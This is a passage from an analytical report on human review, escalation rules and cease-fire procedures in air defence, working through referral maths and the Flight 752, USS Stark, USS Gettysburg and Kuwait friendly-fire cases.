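Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, some model had given the correct answer. This suggests using disagreement to trigger human review instead of letting the majority decide. With 15 models, reviewing every case with any dissent would probably flag far too many, so designers would need to test how many dissenting models to require. Even unanimous agreement would not prove that an answer was right.

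A different model also can't correct an outdated record, such as the one for the Minab school, if that record is its only input. Like a human reviewer, it needs its own evidence, such as the public information that Maven now uses more than before, and it should produce its verdict before it receives the first one.

Some of the best checks may be much simpler than a second AI model. A short program can test whether a track lies inside an airline corridor, or whether an aircraft the crew believes is diving has climbed over the last minute. Such a program has no general understanding of the situation, but if it has its own data, it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

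## Escalation rules and what to do when time runs out

When two checks disagree, the person with the authority to decide between them may be on another ship or at a distant headquarters. An escalation rule specifies how to reach that person and what the crew should do if no answer comes. In 2020 an Iranian missile operator got no reply from his command post and shot down an airliner. In 1987 the crew of an American frigate had the authority they needed but waited too long to use it, and two missiles hit the ship.

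### The parts of an escalation rule

| Part | Question it settles | Example for an unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which cases go to a higher authority? | Two IFF readings conflict and the aircraft is within 60 kilometres |
| Recipient | Who decides, and who takes over if that person is away? | The sector commander, then a named deputy on a separate line |
| Deadline | When must the answer arrive? | 60 seconds after the trigger |
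| Information | What does the recipient need? | Both IFF readings, the height over the last minute and the age of each item |
| Default | What does the crew do without an answer? | Keep tracking and sending warnings, but hold fire |

Planners should set the deadline by working back from the last moment the crew could launch. They should also allow for a recipient who can't answer. If a commander and a deputy each answer in time in 80 per cent of cases, and their failures are independent, at least one will answer in time in 96 per cent of cases. If half of each person's failures come from a radio they share, the figure drops to 89 per cent.

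As the Vincennes case showed, the message should contain observations as well as a conclusion.

### Chow's rule for doubtful cases

C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the classic rule for referring doubtful cases in 1957 and developed it further in 1970. Suppose a correct decision costs nothing, a wrong one costs E, and asking a person costs R. If the system's confidence c is the true chance that its answer is right, acting on that answer costs (1 − c) × E on average. The system should therefore refer the case when

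(1 − c) × E > R, which is the same as c < 1 − R ÷ E

If an error does 20 times as much harm as a referral, the system should refer every case in which its confidence is below 95 per cent. The estimate of a referral's harm has to include the mistakes the recipient will make as well as the delay.

The rule fails if the system's confidence figures don match how often it is right. Suppose a system reports 97 per cent confidence but is right only 80 per cent of the time in such cases. Acting on its answer then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 20, or 4, which is four times the loss from asking, but the rule never refers the case to a person. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were often overconfident.

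A well-calibrated system can become unreliable when it is used where hostile aircraft are rarer than in its test data. Suppose half of the aircraft in the test data are hostile, and the system's "97 per cent hostile" label is accurate there. The evidence behind that label has a likelihood ratio of about 32. Where only one aircraft in 100 is hostile, the same evidence gives odds of 32 to 99, or roughly a one-in-four chance that the aircraft is hostile. About three-quarters of these labels would be wrong, and the rule would refer none of them.

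The rule also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. With the losses used earlier for a review gate, firing on a harmless aircraft is a loss of 100 and failing to fire on a real threat is a loss of 20. If p is the chance that the aircraft is hostile, the expected loss is (1 − p) × 100 for firing and p × 20 for holding fire. If a referral adds a loss of 1, the crew should fire without asking only when p is above 99 per cent and hold fire without asking only when p is below 5 per cent.

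Asking becomes more expensive as a threat gets closer.

| Cost of asking | Hold fire without asking | Ask | Fire without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% | 5% to 99% | Above 99% |
| 5 | Below 25% | 25% to 95% | Above 95% |
| 10 | Below 50% | 50% to 90% | Above 90% |
| 17 or more | Below 83% | Never | Above 83% |

The last row is the default when time runs out. Its threshold is 100 ÷ (100 + 20), or 83 per cent. If a missed missile could sink the ship, raising the loss from 20 to 350, the threshold would drop to 22 per cent. A crew can't do these sums during an attack, so planners have to turn them into simple rules beforehand. The legal duty to verify targets applies whatever loss values the planners choose.

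### Who has the authority to answer

Identification authority and engagement authority can belong to different people, so the escalation rule should separate questions about what an aircraft is from requests for permission to fire. Another ship's crew or an air traffic controller may be the best people to ask about the aircraft's identity, because they have evidence even though they can't order a shot. Only the holder of engagement authority can give permission to fire.

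The weapons control status determines what a crew may do if nobody answers. Under "free" the crew may fire at an unidentified aircraft, while under "tight" or "hold" it must wait. Changing the status from "tight" to "free" reverses the default for every unidentified aircraft in the area, including airliners with broken transponders.

Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, self-defence is inherent in all weapon control procedures and so is an exception under every status, but it may not extend to defending others. A crew that believes a missile is coming straight at its battery can fire, as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado in 2003. The same crew might need permission to protect a nearby city. An escalation rule that covers only ordinary engagements will therefore miss some of the most hurried decisions.

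### How many seconds a ship has

A ship's radar can't detect a low missile until the missile comes over the horizon. The usual approximation for the distance is

distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with heights in metres

The factor of 4.12 allows for air normally bending radar waves slightly downwards. With a radar at 16 metres and a missile at 4 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (√16 + √4), or about 25 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that in 82 seconds.

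The crew gets only part of this time. Suppose the ship must destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second. The system needs 10 seconds to establish a track and another 10 to assign and launch the interceptor. If the captain wants time to check the result and fire again, the first interception must happen about 12 kilometres away.

| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s, one shot | Missile at 300 m/s, time for a second shot | Missile at 900 m/s, one shot |
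|---|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the interception | 66 | 42 | 22 |
| Establishing a track | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Assigning and launching | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Interceptor's flight | −5 | −12 | −5 |
| Left for people | 41 | 10 | None (3 seconds short) |

An officer can read one screen and perhaps ask one short question in 41 seconds, and can approve or refuse in 10. This ship would be too late against the fastest missile even if it fired automatically. The 17 seconds calculated earlier for such a missile did not include the system's reaction time.

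Earlier detection helps more than faster approval. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres could in principle detect the same low missile from about 400 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile would take about 22 minutes to arrive. If the crew used that time, they could escalate the case while the decision was still easy to reverse.

### Flight 752 and the unanswered call

At about two in the morning on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases that housed American troops. Iran expected retaliation and moved missile launchers to positions around Tehran, but left the airspace over the city open. One launcher, west of the capital, was a Russian-made Tor-M1, a vehicle with its own radars and short-range missiles.

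Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran's main international airport at 6:12. According to Iran's investigators, the launcher's direction reading was off by 105 degrees because of human error during a short move earlier that morning. The airliner was coming from the southeast, but the operator would have seen it approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The timeline comes from the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which relies on Iran's reports for most of the military events.

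| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:55 | Flight 752 receives clearance to start its engines, after military approval |
| 6:12 | The aircraft takes off |
| 6:13:56 | The operator detects it and classifies it as a threat |
| 6:14:19 | He tries to report it to a coordination centre, which has no record of the message |
| 6:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 6:14:56 | The missile explodes near the aircraft |
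| 6:15:09 | He fires a second missile |
| 6:18:23 | The aircraft crashes, killing all 176 people on board |

The operator fired 43 seconds after detecting the aircraft and 20 seconds after trying to report it. The standing order was to hold fire unless the centre gave permission, according to Janes (2020), a defence publisher. Following that default would have saved everyone on board. But the launcher accepted a fire command without the centre's approval, so Iran's escalation rule depended entirely on the operator obeying it, even if frightened or overconfident.

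The centre that never received the operator's message might have recognised the mistake immediately. Janes identifies it as the Air Defense Coordination Center, which had cleared the flight for start-up, according to the *Factual Report* that Iran's accident investigators issued in July 2020. The Government of Canada's team was more cautious, because Iran had not explained where the centre stood in the chain of command or whether flight information reached the launcher.

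### Canada's criticism of Iran's account

In its final report, published in March 2021, Iran blamed the misalignment, the failed message, the wrong identification and the unauthorised shot. The Government of Canada's team agreed that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. It found no evidence that anyone had ordered the attack, and nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he fired without permission. It objected mainly that Iran had blamed the operator and declared the rest of the military's conduct outside the scope of the investigation.

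The Canadian team doubted several parts of Iran's account. Iran said the crew had moved the vehicle 100 metres at 4:54, causing the misalignment, and then left the system on standby until 6:07. The team found it hard to believe that a launcher on the highest alert would have been inactive for more than an hour. They also noted that such a short move doesn't normally require the crew to realign the system.

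Experts told the team that although the misalignment made the aircraft's direction appear wrong, it should not have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or hidden that it was climbing. But a Tor can't easily tell airliners from cruise missiles by itself, and its IFF equipment may have been incompatible with civilian transponders. Its crew therefore needed information from the command post more than the crew of a better-equipped system would have.

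Nine flights had left the airport since midnight, four of them after the reported move. The Canadians concluded that commanders had very likely missed several chances to notice that the launcher was showing aircraft in the wrong place. That conclusion is weaker if the system really was on standby, because the last of those four flights left at 5:39. But even a crew that had just switched on its radar could have compared one known aircraft's position with the airport's data before allowing anyone to fire.

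The communications failure is also unexplained. Iranian officials suggested jamming or an overloaded network, but the Canadians found no evidence of jamming. An overload should have affected other launchers too, and Iran did not report that any were affected. Iran also did not explain what backup communications the crew had.

Before the attack, Iran's military had judged the risk of misidentifying flights from Tehran to be "low". Flight 752's only protection was military approval before departure, and Iran gave airlines no warning. Closing the airspace for a few hours would have protected every flight without relying on the operator, the radio or the launcher's alignment.

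Canada had a stake in the case because 55 of the dead were Canadian citizens and it was seeking reparations. Its team drew on classified information that outsiders can't check, and had no access to Iran's witnesses or the launcher's recordings. But many of its strongest criticisms are based on Iran's own figures, such as the 20-second wait and the earlier departures. These criticisms suggest that the operator's decision was the last failure in a badly planned system.

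### An hour's warning on USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter flew south over the Persian Gulf. An American radar aircraft was tracking it and the destroyer USS Coontz was relaying the fighter's position, so the crew of the frigate USS Stark knew about the fighter for more than an hour before it attacked.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's inquiry. In the copy provided by the U.S. Navy (2018), censors removed his opinions but left most of a minute-by-minute account. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* quotes some of the missing opinions and gives the first and last distances in the table, which are in nautical miles.

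| Time | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20:15 | – | The captain tells the Tactical Action Officer to watch the aircraft closely |
| 20:50 | – | The operator of the ship's close-in gun leaves for the toilet |
| 20:58 | 70 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft at about the time the captain goes to his cabin |
| 21:03 | 43 | A petty officer asks to radio a warning, and the Tactical Action Officer tells him to wait |
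| 21:05 | 32.5 | The aircraft turns towards the ship, and nobody in the combat information centre notices |
| 21:07 | 22.5 | The aircraft fires its first missile; the officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 21:08 | – | The aircraft fires again, and the ship sends its first warning |
| 21:09 | – | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

Thirty-seven sailors died, and the Stark fired no weapons, although its rules of engagement gave the captain both the right and the responsibility to defend the ship. The rules included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

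When the Tactical Action Officer finally tried to escalate the case to the captain, an ensign called the captain's cabin and then the bridge but couldn't reach him. The ship's second-in-command was already in the room and had written authority to take over in an emergency, but he had come to discuss administrative work and had not asked about the aircraft. He was sitting at the weapons console, and the ensign had to ask him to move so that he could start it up.

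The crew's expectations made a late response more likely. Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 such missions in the previous nine months, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and American ships were used to seeing them pass. Intelligence officers had warned the Stark about an indiscriminate attack, but after so many harmless flights, the crew could easily have expected another. The captain and his officers also disagreed about the readiness level he had set. He believed it was yellow, while the Tactical Action Officer believed it was white.

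### Would the close-in gun have saved the ship?

The Stark carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can fire at incoming missiles without further human approval in automatic mode. Captain Glenn Brindel said the crew normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at non-hostile low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. But the U.S. Navy's inquiry found that the gun was on standby throughout the attack, and that nobody had switched it even to manual.

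The difference matters because in manual mode the gun would not have fired, but it should still have sounded an alarm when its radar tracked something, as an official explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. The operator of the ship's electronic warfare console had switched off a separate missile alarm there. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that he found it went off too easily and distracted him.

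Sharp concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Brindel admitted problems with the watch but argued that the ship's radars and electronics had not worked as advertised, according to the same paper's *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*.

The gun's record partly supports both views. The gun had intermittently failed a test because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since 22 March. The missiles also approached near the edge of its firing arc, and the ship never turned to give it a clear shot. Automatic mode would have given the Stark a better chance, but we can't know whether it would have stopped both missiles.

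The crew could have taken other steps that posed little risk to a harmless aircraft. Three days earlier, an Iraqi Mirage had come within 39 miles of the Coontz. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, that ship radioed the pilot, turned side-on, put a missile on its launcher and armed its chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The pilot never turned towards the ship. He may not have intended to attack, so we can't be sure these steps deterred him, but they would have left the Coontz much better prepared for an attack.

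### Why one default can't cover both cases

No single rule for unsure crews, whether to hold fire or to shoot, would have protected both Flight 752 and the Stark. Holding fire would have spared the airliner, but the Stark would still have been hit. A rule to shoot might have saved the Stark, but the Iranian operator would then have destroyed the airliner under orders. The two cases differed in their surroundings and likely losses. The Iranian launcher stood near a working airport, where most aircraft were civilian. The Stark faced an armed fighter that had turned towards it, and one missile could kill dozens of its crew.

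Changing the default after each disaster can also make the opposite mistake more likely. The Navy revised its rules of engagement after the attack on the Stark killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months after that attack, the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, and Admiral Crowe's endorsement of Fogarty's report listed the Stark as part of the background. That doesn't prove the first accident caused the second, but a captain who remembered those deaths had a strong reason to fear waiting too long.

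Many defaults fall between firing and doing nothing. The Stark's crew could have sent a warning at 43 miles, turned the ship, armed its chaff and put the gun's operator back at his console. Each step would have gained time or improved the ship's defences, and the crew could have undone them all if the fighter had flown past. Locking a fire-control radar onto the aircraft needs more care, because the pilot may take it as the start of an attack.

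### Prior authorisation within limits

Prior authorisation lets a commander choose a different default for each situation. For a few minutes, a commander can let a ship fire automatically at objects that behave like missiles, while still requiring permission before a launcher near an airport fires. The limits in this table are illustrative.

| Limit | Close-in gun on a frigate | Missile launcher near an airport |
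|---|---|---|
| Place | Within 2 kilometres of the ship, away from friendly ships and helicopters | Outside all airline routes |
| Time | For 30 minutes after a warning of possible attack | Only while the airspace is closed to civilian flights |
| Target type | Below 30 metres, faster than 250 metres per second and heading for the ship | Matches a known missile's speed and flight path, and is not climbing |
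| What cancels it | A failed radar test, or a friendly aircraft entering the zone | A failed alignment check, a lost link or the reopening of the airspace |

Under limits like these, the Stark's gun could have fired at both missiles but not at an airliner at cruising height. Brindel's concern about friendly aircraft would remain, since a friendly jet flying fast and low towards the ship could meet the same definition. The commander would have to keep friendly pilots out of that zone or accept the risk.

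Flight 752 shows why one limit isn't enough. A 105-degree error in a launcher's direction reading could put an airline route inside its permitted firing zone and make the aircraft appear to be coming from Iraq. A rule limiting where the launcher could fire would fail along with the operator's judgement, because both would depend on that reading. A rule against firing at climbing targets, or one tied to the airport's timetable and closure orders, would probably still have worked.

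Authorisations should also expire unless somebody renews them, and the display should show how many minutes remain. Otherwise, if a commander authorises automatic fire during an attack and nobody cancels it, the next crew may take over with it still enabled while friendly aircraft are returning.

### What to do when the link fails

A crew that hears nothing may not know whether the commander is busy, the radio has broken or an enemy is jamming it. The default action when contact is lost should depend on what the weapon needed the link for. The Stark's gun could detect and track a missile without help from headquarters, so a broken radio would have been a poor reason to disarm it. The Tor crew near Tehran depended on their command post to tell airliners from missiles, so when they lost contact they no longer had much of the evidence they needed to fire safely.

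In a commentary for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli similarly argues that an autonomous weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it fails, but regain it slowly. If software restored permission after one clear signal, an enemy could influence when the weapon was allowed to fire by jamming the link in pulses. Oktenli would instead restore permission only after good evidence had lasted for a set time, or after independent confirmation or a new human decision. This rule also uses hysteresis, here for permission to fire. He would also tie each permission to the target track and software version that justified it, so that it couldn't pass to a different aircraft.

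An enemy who understood this rule might jam the link continuously and attack while the weapon held its fire. Oktenli replies that leaving a weapon with full authority would treat uncertainty as permission to act. He suggests keeping the functions that good evidence still supports, such as tracking, moving and relaying data, and perhaps allowing fire at target types that several onboard sensors can confirm. This is sensible, but he gives no test results. A ship under missile attack may well be jammed too, so its close-in defences should keep working.

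### The case against waiting for approval

Human approval can be too slow in a mass attack. If 20 missiles cross the horizon together and the crew has 41 seconds, an officer who needs 10 seconds for each target can approve only four shots, so 16 missiles get through even if all four decisions are correct. Asking headquarters would take longer, and the enemy would probably attack the radios first. Andrew Metrick, an analyst quoted in CNAS (2023), warns that a unit that needs a command post's permission to fire will fail when communications break.

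Approval at that speed may also give people little real control. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure real control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). On this view, an officer who presses a button every few seconds adds delay and a chance of error, and takes the blame for a decision the computer made.

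Bode and Watts respond to the same problem by asking for international law to prohibit the development of autonomous weapons that don't meet their three conditions for meaningful control. If those conditions applied to every shot, however, a ship would have no usable defence against the fastest missiles.

For these missiles, it is better for people to decide earlier, when they set the limits for automatic fire. A large attack is also easier to identify, because 20 airliners would not approach together 4 metres above the sea. Individual approval therefore often adds the least evidence when it is slowest. The system should still require detections from two different kinds of sensor before it treats an attack as real, because in 1979 and 1980 faulty data made nuclear warning screens show mass attacks that were not happening.

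This argument doesn't justify automatic fire at a target just because it is one of many, or at a single unidentified aircraft that is still several minutes away. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes more than eight minutes to cover 25 kilometres. At 10 seconds per target, three officers could individually approve fire at 100 such drones in under six minutes. The commander can keep individual approval for those cases and return to it for other targets as soon as the missile attack ends.

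## Stopping fire and preventing a repeat

Once a crew has fired on the wrong target, every review gate has failed and the crew can only limit the harm. They may be able to stop the missile in flight, but they have a better chance of preventing the next shot, if somebody gives the order quickly and the people at the consoles hear it. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American jet and fired at another about a minute later. After ceasing fire, a crew has to withdraw the wrong identity from every unit that received it and decide when it is safe to fire again.

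### Cease fire, hold fire and break engage

American forces use several orders to stop an engagement, and the orders treat a missile in flight differently.

| Order | New shots | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Cease fire | Stop, but the crew keeps tracking the target | Continue to the target |
| Hold fire | Stop at once | The crew destroys them if the weapon allows it |
| Break engage | Stop against one track | Depends on the weapon |

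A crew that correctly obeys "cease fire" will let a missile already in flight hit a friendly jet. "Hold fire" is the right order in that case, but it sounds like the weapons control status "hold", which still allows firing in self-defence. Few people will choose their words carefully when they have just realised that a ship is shooting at its own aircraft, so crews should practise treating any stop call that mentions a friendly aircraft as "hold fire".

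### Can a missile in flight be stopped?

The Gettysburg fired the Standard Missile-2 (SM-2), which depends on the ship for most of its flight. The ship radios course corrections, and near the end one of its radars illuminates the target so that the missile can home in on the reflection. The crew can in principle stop the missile by cutting off this guidance or ordering it to destroy itself, although versions that also have a heat-seeking sensor might continue without the ship's guidance. Newer Patriot interceptors and many air-to-air missiles switch on their own radar near the target, which leaves the launching crew with much less control. A short-range heat-seeking missile usually needs nothing from the aircraft after launch, and a gun crew cannot call back a shell after firing it.

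Even with the right missile, there is very little time to stop it. If a jet is 20 kilometres away and the missile averages 1,000 metres per second, the flight lasts about 20 seconds. Suppose the pilot needs 5 seconds to recognise the danger and call the ship, a sailor 5 to understand the call and repeat it, an officer 5 to give the order, and an operator 3 to carry it out. Stopping the missile then takes 18 seconds, or 13 if the sailor who hears the call can stop it without waiting for the officer.

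The operator might mistakenly abort a missile that was about to destroy a real threat. The ship may have time to fire again at a distant target, but it won't if an incoming missile is a few seconds away, so the operator's power to abort should probably not extend to last-second defence.

### Seven days together out of 45

The Gettysburg was responsible for air defence in the strike group led by the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The Navy published its investigation on 4 December 2025, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command summarised it in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). The investigation identified the causes as too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and crew members' failure to challenge mistakes.

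The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched on the evening of 21 December. Members of its watch team did not understand when the strikes would happen or how the jets would return.

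The ship's equipment was also unreliable. Link 16 had been failing for weeks. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that aircraft use it to automatically send their position and identity in messages known as Precise Participant Location and Identification. Watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, told investigators that the IFF system often failed too. It sometimes showed old replies, left out replies in Mode 5, an encrypted military mode, or failed to match replies with the ships' shared tracks.

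These faults could remove both of a friendly jet's main electronic signs of identity at once. A crew that knew this could have asked the carrier about each unidentified aircraft. But the watch in the cruiser's combat information centre changed as the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025).

### Five minutes on the Gettysburg

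Air Force Times gives the most detailed published timeline from the 152-page report. The times below are in Greenwich Mean Time on 21 December, when it was already early morning on 22 December in the Red Sea.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier launches its planned strikes |
| 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some strike jets to air defence |
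| Before 23:25 | The jets return to land, and the cruiser's crew believes that all friendly aircraft are already back |
| 23:25 | The cruiser fires at an F/A-18; the strike group's lawyer sees friendly tracks where the screen had shown a cruise missile; a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| Moments later | The two aviators eject just before the missile hits |
| By 23:26 | The cruiser fires at a second F/A-18, and the missile misses |
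| Until almost 23:30 | The battle watch captain gives no order to break engage, hold fire or cease fire |

The first jet was acting as a tanker and had recently refuelled the second. Its crew initially thought the missile was chasing a drone. A helicopter crew that watched the missile overhead said nobody had given a warning before the shot, according to Business Insider. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

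The jets had appeared as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The mistake was easier to make because the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on an E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft that watches for threats from above the fleet, also had a fault. TWZ adds that the two ships gave the aircrews conflicting information.

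The danger from real missiles was serious. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023 and had fired drones and cruise missiles at the group that same night. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, had told his superiors that he was concerned about the reassignment of the strike jets. Even so, the investigation called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him.

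A count of the aircraft still in the air might have prevented both shots. A carrier's crew knows how many aircraft have launched and how many have landed. If the count showed three jets still in the air, the cruiser's crew would have had a good reason to check whether three unknown aircraft approaching the carrier were those jets. The count does not depend on Link 16 or IFF, and someone could pass it on by voice every few minutes.

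The battle watch captain, who ran the strike group's watch, had about a minute to prevent the second shot. TWZ reports that crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The pilots or others could have made those calls, so the report is consistent with the captain's silence. An order from him might not have reached the right console in time either. At one shot a minute, however, a five-minute delay would leave time for several more shots.

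### Did the ship stop its second missile?

Accounts differ on why the second missile missed. AP (2025) reported that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, while The Washington Times reported that it deactivated. In the investigation, as quoted by TWZ and Air Force Times, the jet's crew said they switched on the afterburners and considered ejecting. They said they saw the missile's motor burn out, felt the aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, and then saw it explode in the water.

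An F/A-18F is about 18 metres long, so the missile passed about 18 to 37 metres away, which fits the 100 feet (30 metres) reported in The Aviationist. The crew could not have seen whether anyone on the ship had cut the missile's guidance. If someone did, the order came too late to be relied on as a safeguard. The pilot's acceleration may also have helped the jet avoid the missile.

### The duty to challenge the captain

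"Forceful backup" is the Navy's name for a crew member's duty to speak up about a mistake and keep pressing the point, even with a superior. *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (Task & Purpose, 2025) quotes the investigation's finding that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The investigation also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stepped in to stop the second shot.

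The finding covers the whole group, and people on different ships held different parts of the information, so it is compatible with the evidence that the cruiser's operators did not know about the IFF fault. Sailors can hardly challenge a label forcefully if they do not know that the equipment behind it is broken, so the ship needed better fault reports as well as sailors more willing to speak up.

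People who have trained together for only two days may also be slow to tell another ship's captain that he is wrong. A strike group official complained to investigators that the short exercise had left no chance to say "that does not work" and try something else.

A protocol can make a challenge easier by giving it an automatic effect. When an officer on the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft was commercial, the captain raised a hand in response and the engagement continued. Suppose anyone in the room could block a launch at a track for ten seconds by saying "friendly, hold fire". The captain could cancel the block by stating the evidence that the target was hostile. A mistaken challenge would delay a launch by a few seconds, and a junior sailor would not have to win an argument to pause it.

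Even ten seconds may be too long against a sea-skimming missile. In that case, the captain should be able to cancel the block immediately, and the system should record the cancellation.

### Repairs without published results

The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in the Aegis combat system, officials told TWZ. Officials had found that the IFF problem affected other ships besides the Gettysburg. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for applying lessons from accidents to future training, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

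These steps address causes the investigation identified, but the published figures cover only money and courses, so they don't show whether crews now make fewer identification errors. A useful measure would be how often crews in exercises notice a hidden IFF fault and how long they take to stop firing.

Officials did not publish the penalties. Hodges left the ship in January 2025 at the end of a standard two-year tour, according to The Washington Times. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame in his endorsement of the report. He wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and limited proficiency. His admission is useful because each fault alone may not have seemed serious enough to keep the ship from its air defence role.

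Accounts of the shootdown appeared on social media, and investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be trying to prevent another one. If a suspension rule had put a named person in charge, the aircrew would at least have known who had to approve a return to normal operations.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the Iran war, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six aviators ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gives the time as 11:03 p.m. on 1 March in Washington, which was 7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait.

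CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean missiles fired from the ground or from an aircraft. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that the general consensus pointed to a Patriot battery. But The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, and TWZ noted that the damage to one jet was consistent with an attack from the air. Preliminary assessments summarised by Air Data News suggested that one F/A-18 had fired three missiles, one for each F-15E.

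The Hornet account has better support, though it still depends on unnamed officials. An online video seems to show a Hornet attacking an F-15E at close range, where the Hornet pilot could probably have recognised the other jet by sight. When The Aviationist published *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026), it had not confirmed that the footage was genuine, and the reason for the attack was still unclear. Iranian aircraft were a real threat, since a Qatari F-15 shot down two Iranian Su-24 bombers that week, according to TWZ. In December an AP report still attributed the three losses only to Kuwaiti air defences.

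New Lines asked whether all three jets had failed to answer IFF queries or whether the fault was on the Kuwaiti side. If each transponder had an independent one-in-100 chance of failing, all three would fail together only one time in a million. A shared cause is much more likely, such as wrong codes, a fault in the attacker's equipment or an attacking pilot who did not use IFF. Any of these could affect the next aircraft too, so the first shot should have been a reason to stop and check.

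A radio order to stop firing could have saved the second and third jets only if the pilot's shots were more than a few seconds apart. A rule requiring pilots to check with a controller after each shot, unless the next target is attacking someone, would work even if no one had noticed the mistake yet.

Another case is still under investigation. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American F-16 went down on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, and that the pilot ejected safely.

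### Withdrawing a wrong identity

Stopping fire does not correct the wrong identity, so another ship may still have the same aircraft marked as a cruise missile. The unit that first issued the wrong identity should send a retraction to everyone who received it. If nobody knows which unit that was, the air defence commander should send the retraction.

The retraction should normally change the track to "unknown" and add an order to hold fire on it. Changing it to "friendly" requires positive evidence, because a second hurried mistake could stop units from firing at a real missile. Each receiving unit then has to cancel whatever it based on the old label, including the threat ranking, the assigned weapon and any identity it gave other aircraft in the same formation. It should also reject late copies of the old label. Otherwise, a unit that missed the retraction could send the error back to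 everyone else.

The sender has to repeat the retraction more often when the link loses more messages. Suppose eight units need the retraction and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing any one transmission.

| Times sent | All eight receive it, 10% loss | All eight receive it, 41% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 56% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 99.4% |

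The higher loss rate was calculated earlier for a channel with five simultaneous senders. If jamming or a broken radio cuts off one unit completely, repeating the message over the same link won't help, so the sender also needs a second route, such as a voice circuit, for any unit that does not acknowledge.

### Why one mistake should stop the next shot

A wrongful engagement is evidence that the whole identification process may be faulty. Suppose a ship has a 1 per cent chance of having a systematic fault, such as a broken IFF set. Half of its engagements are wrong if it has the fault, compared with one in 100 if it doesn't.

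| Wrongful engagements so far | Chance of a systematic fault | Chance that the next engagement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.5% |
| One | 34% | 17% |
| Two in a row | 96% | 48% |

By the thresholds worked out earlier, a crew that has run out of time should fire only if its target is more than 83 per cent likely to be hostile, or more than 22 per cent if letting a missile through could sink the ship. In this example, one mistake lowers the chance that the next target is hostile to 82.6 per cent, which is just below 83 per cent and so justifies a halt. After two mistakes the chance is 52 per cent, which is still above 22 per cent, so a halt should not block every shot when the ship could be sunk. A suspension rule therefore needs an exception for missiles that clearly threaten the ship.

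### Three suspension rules

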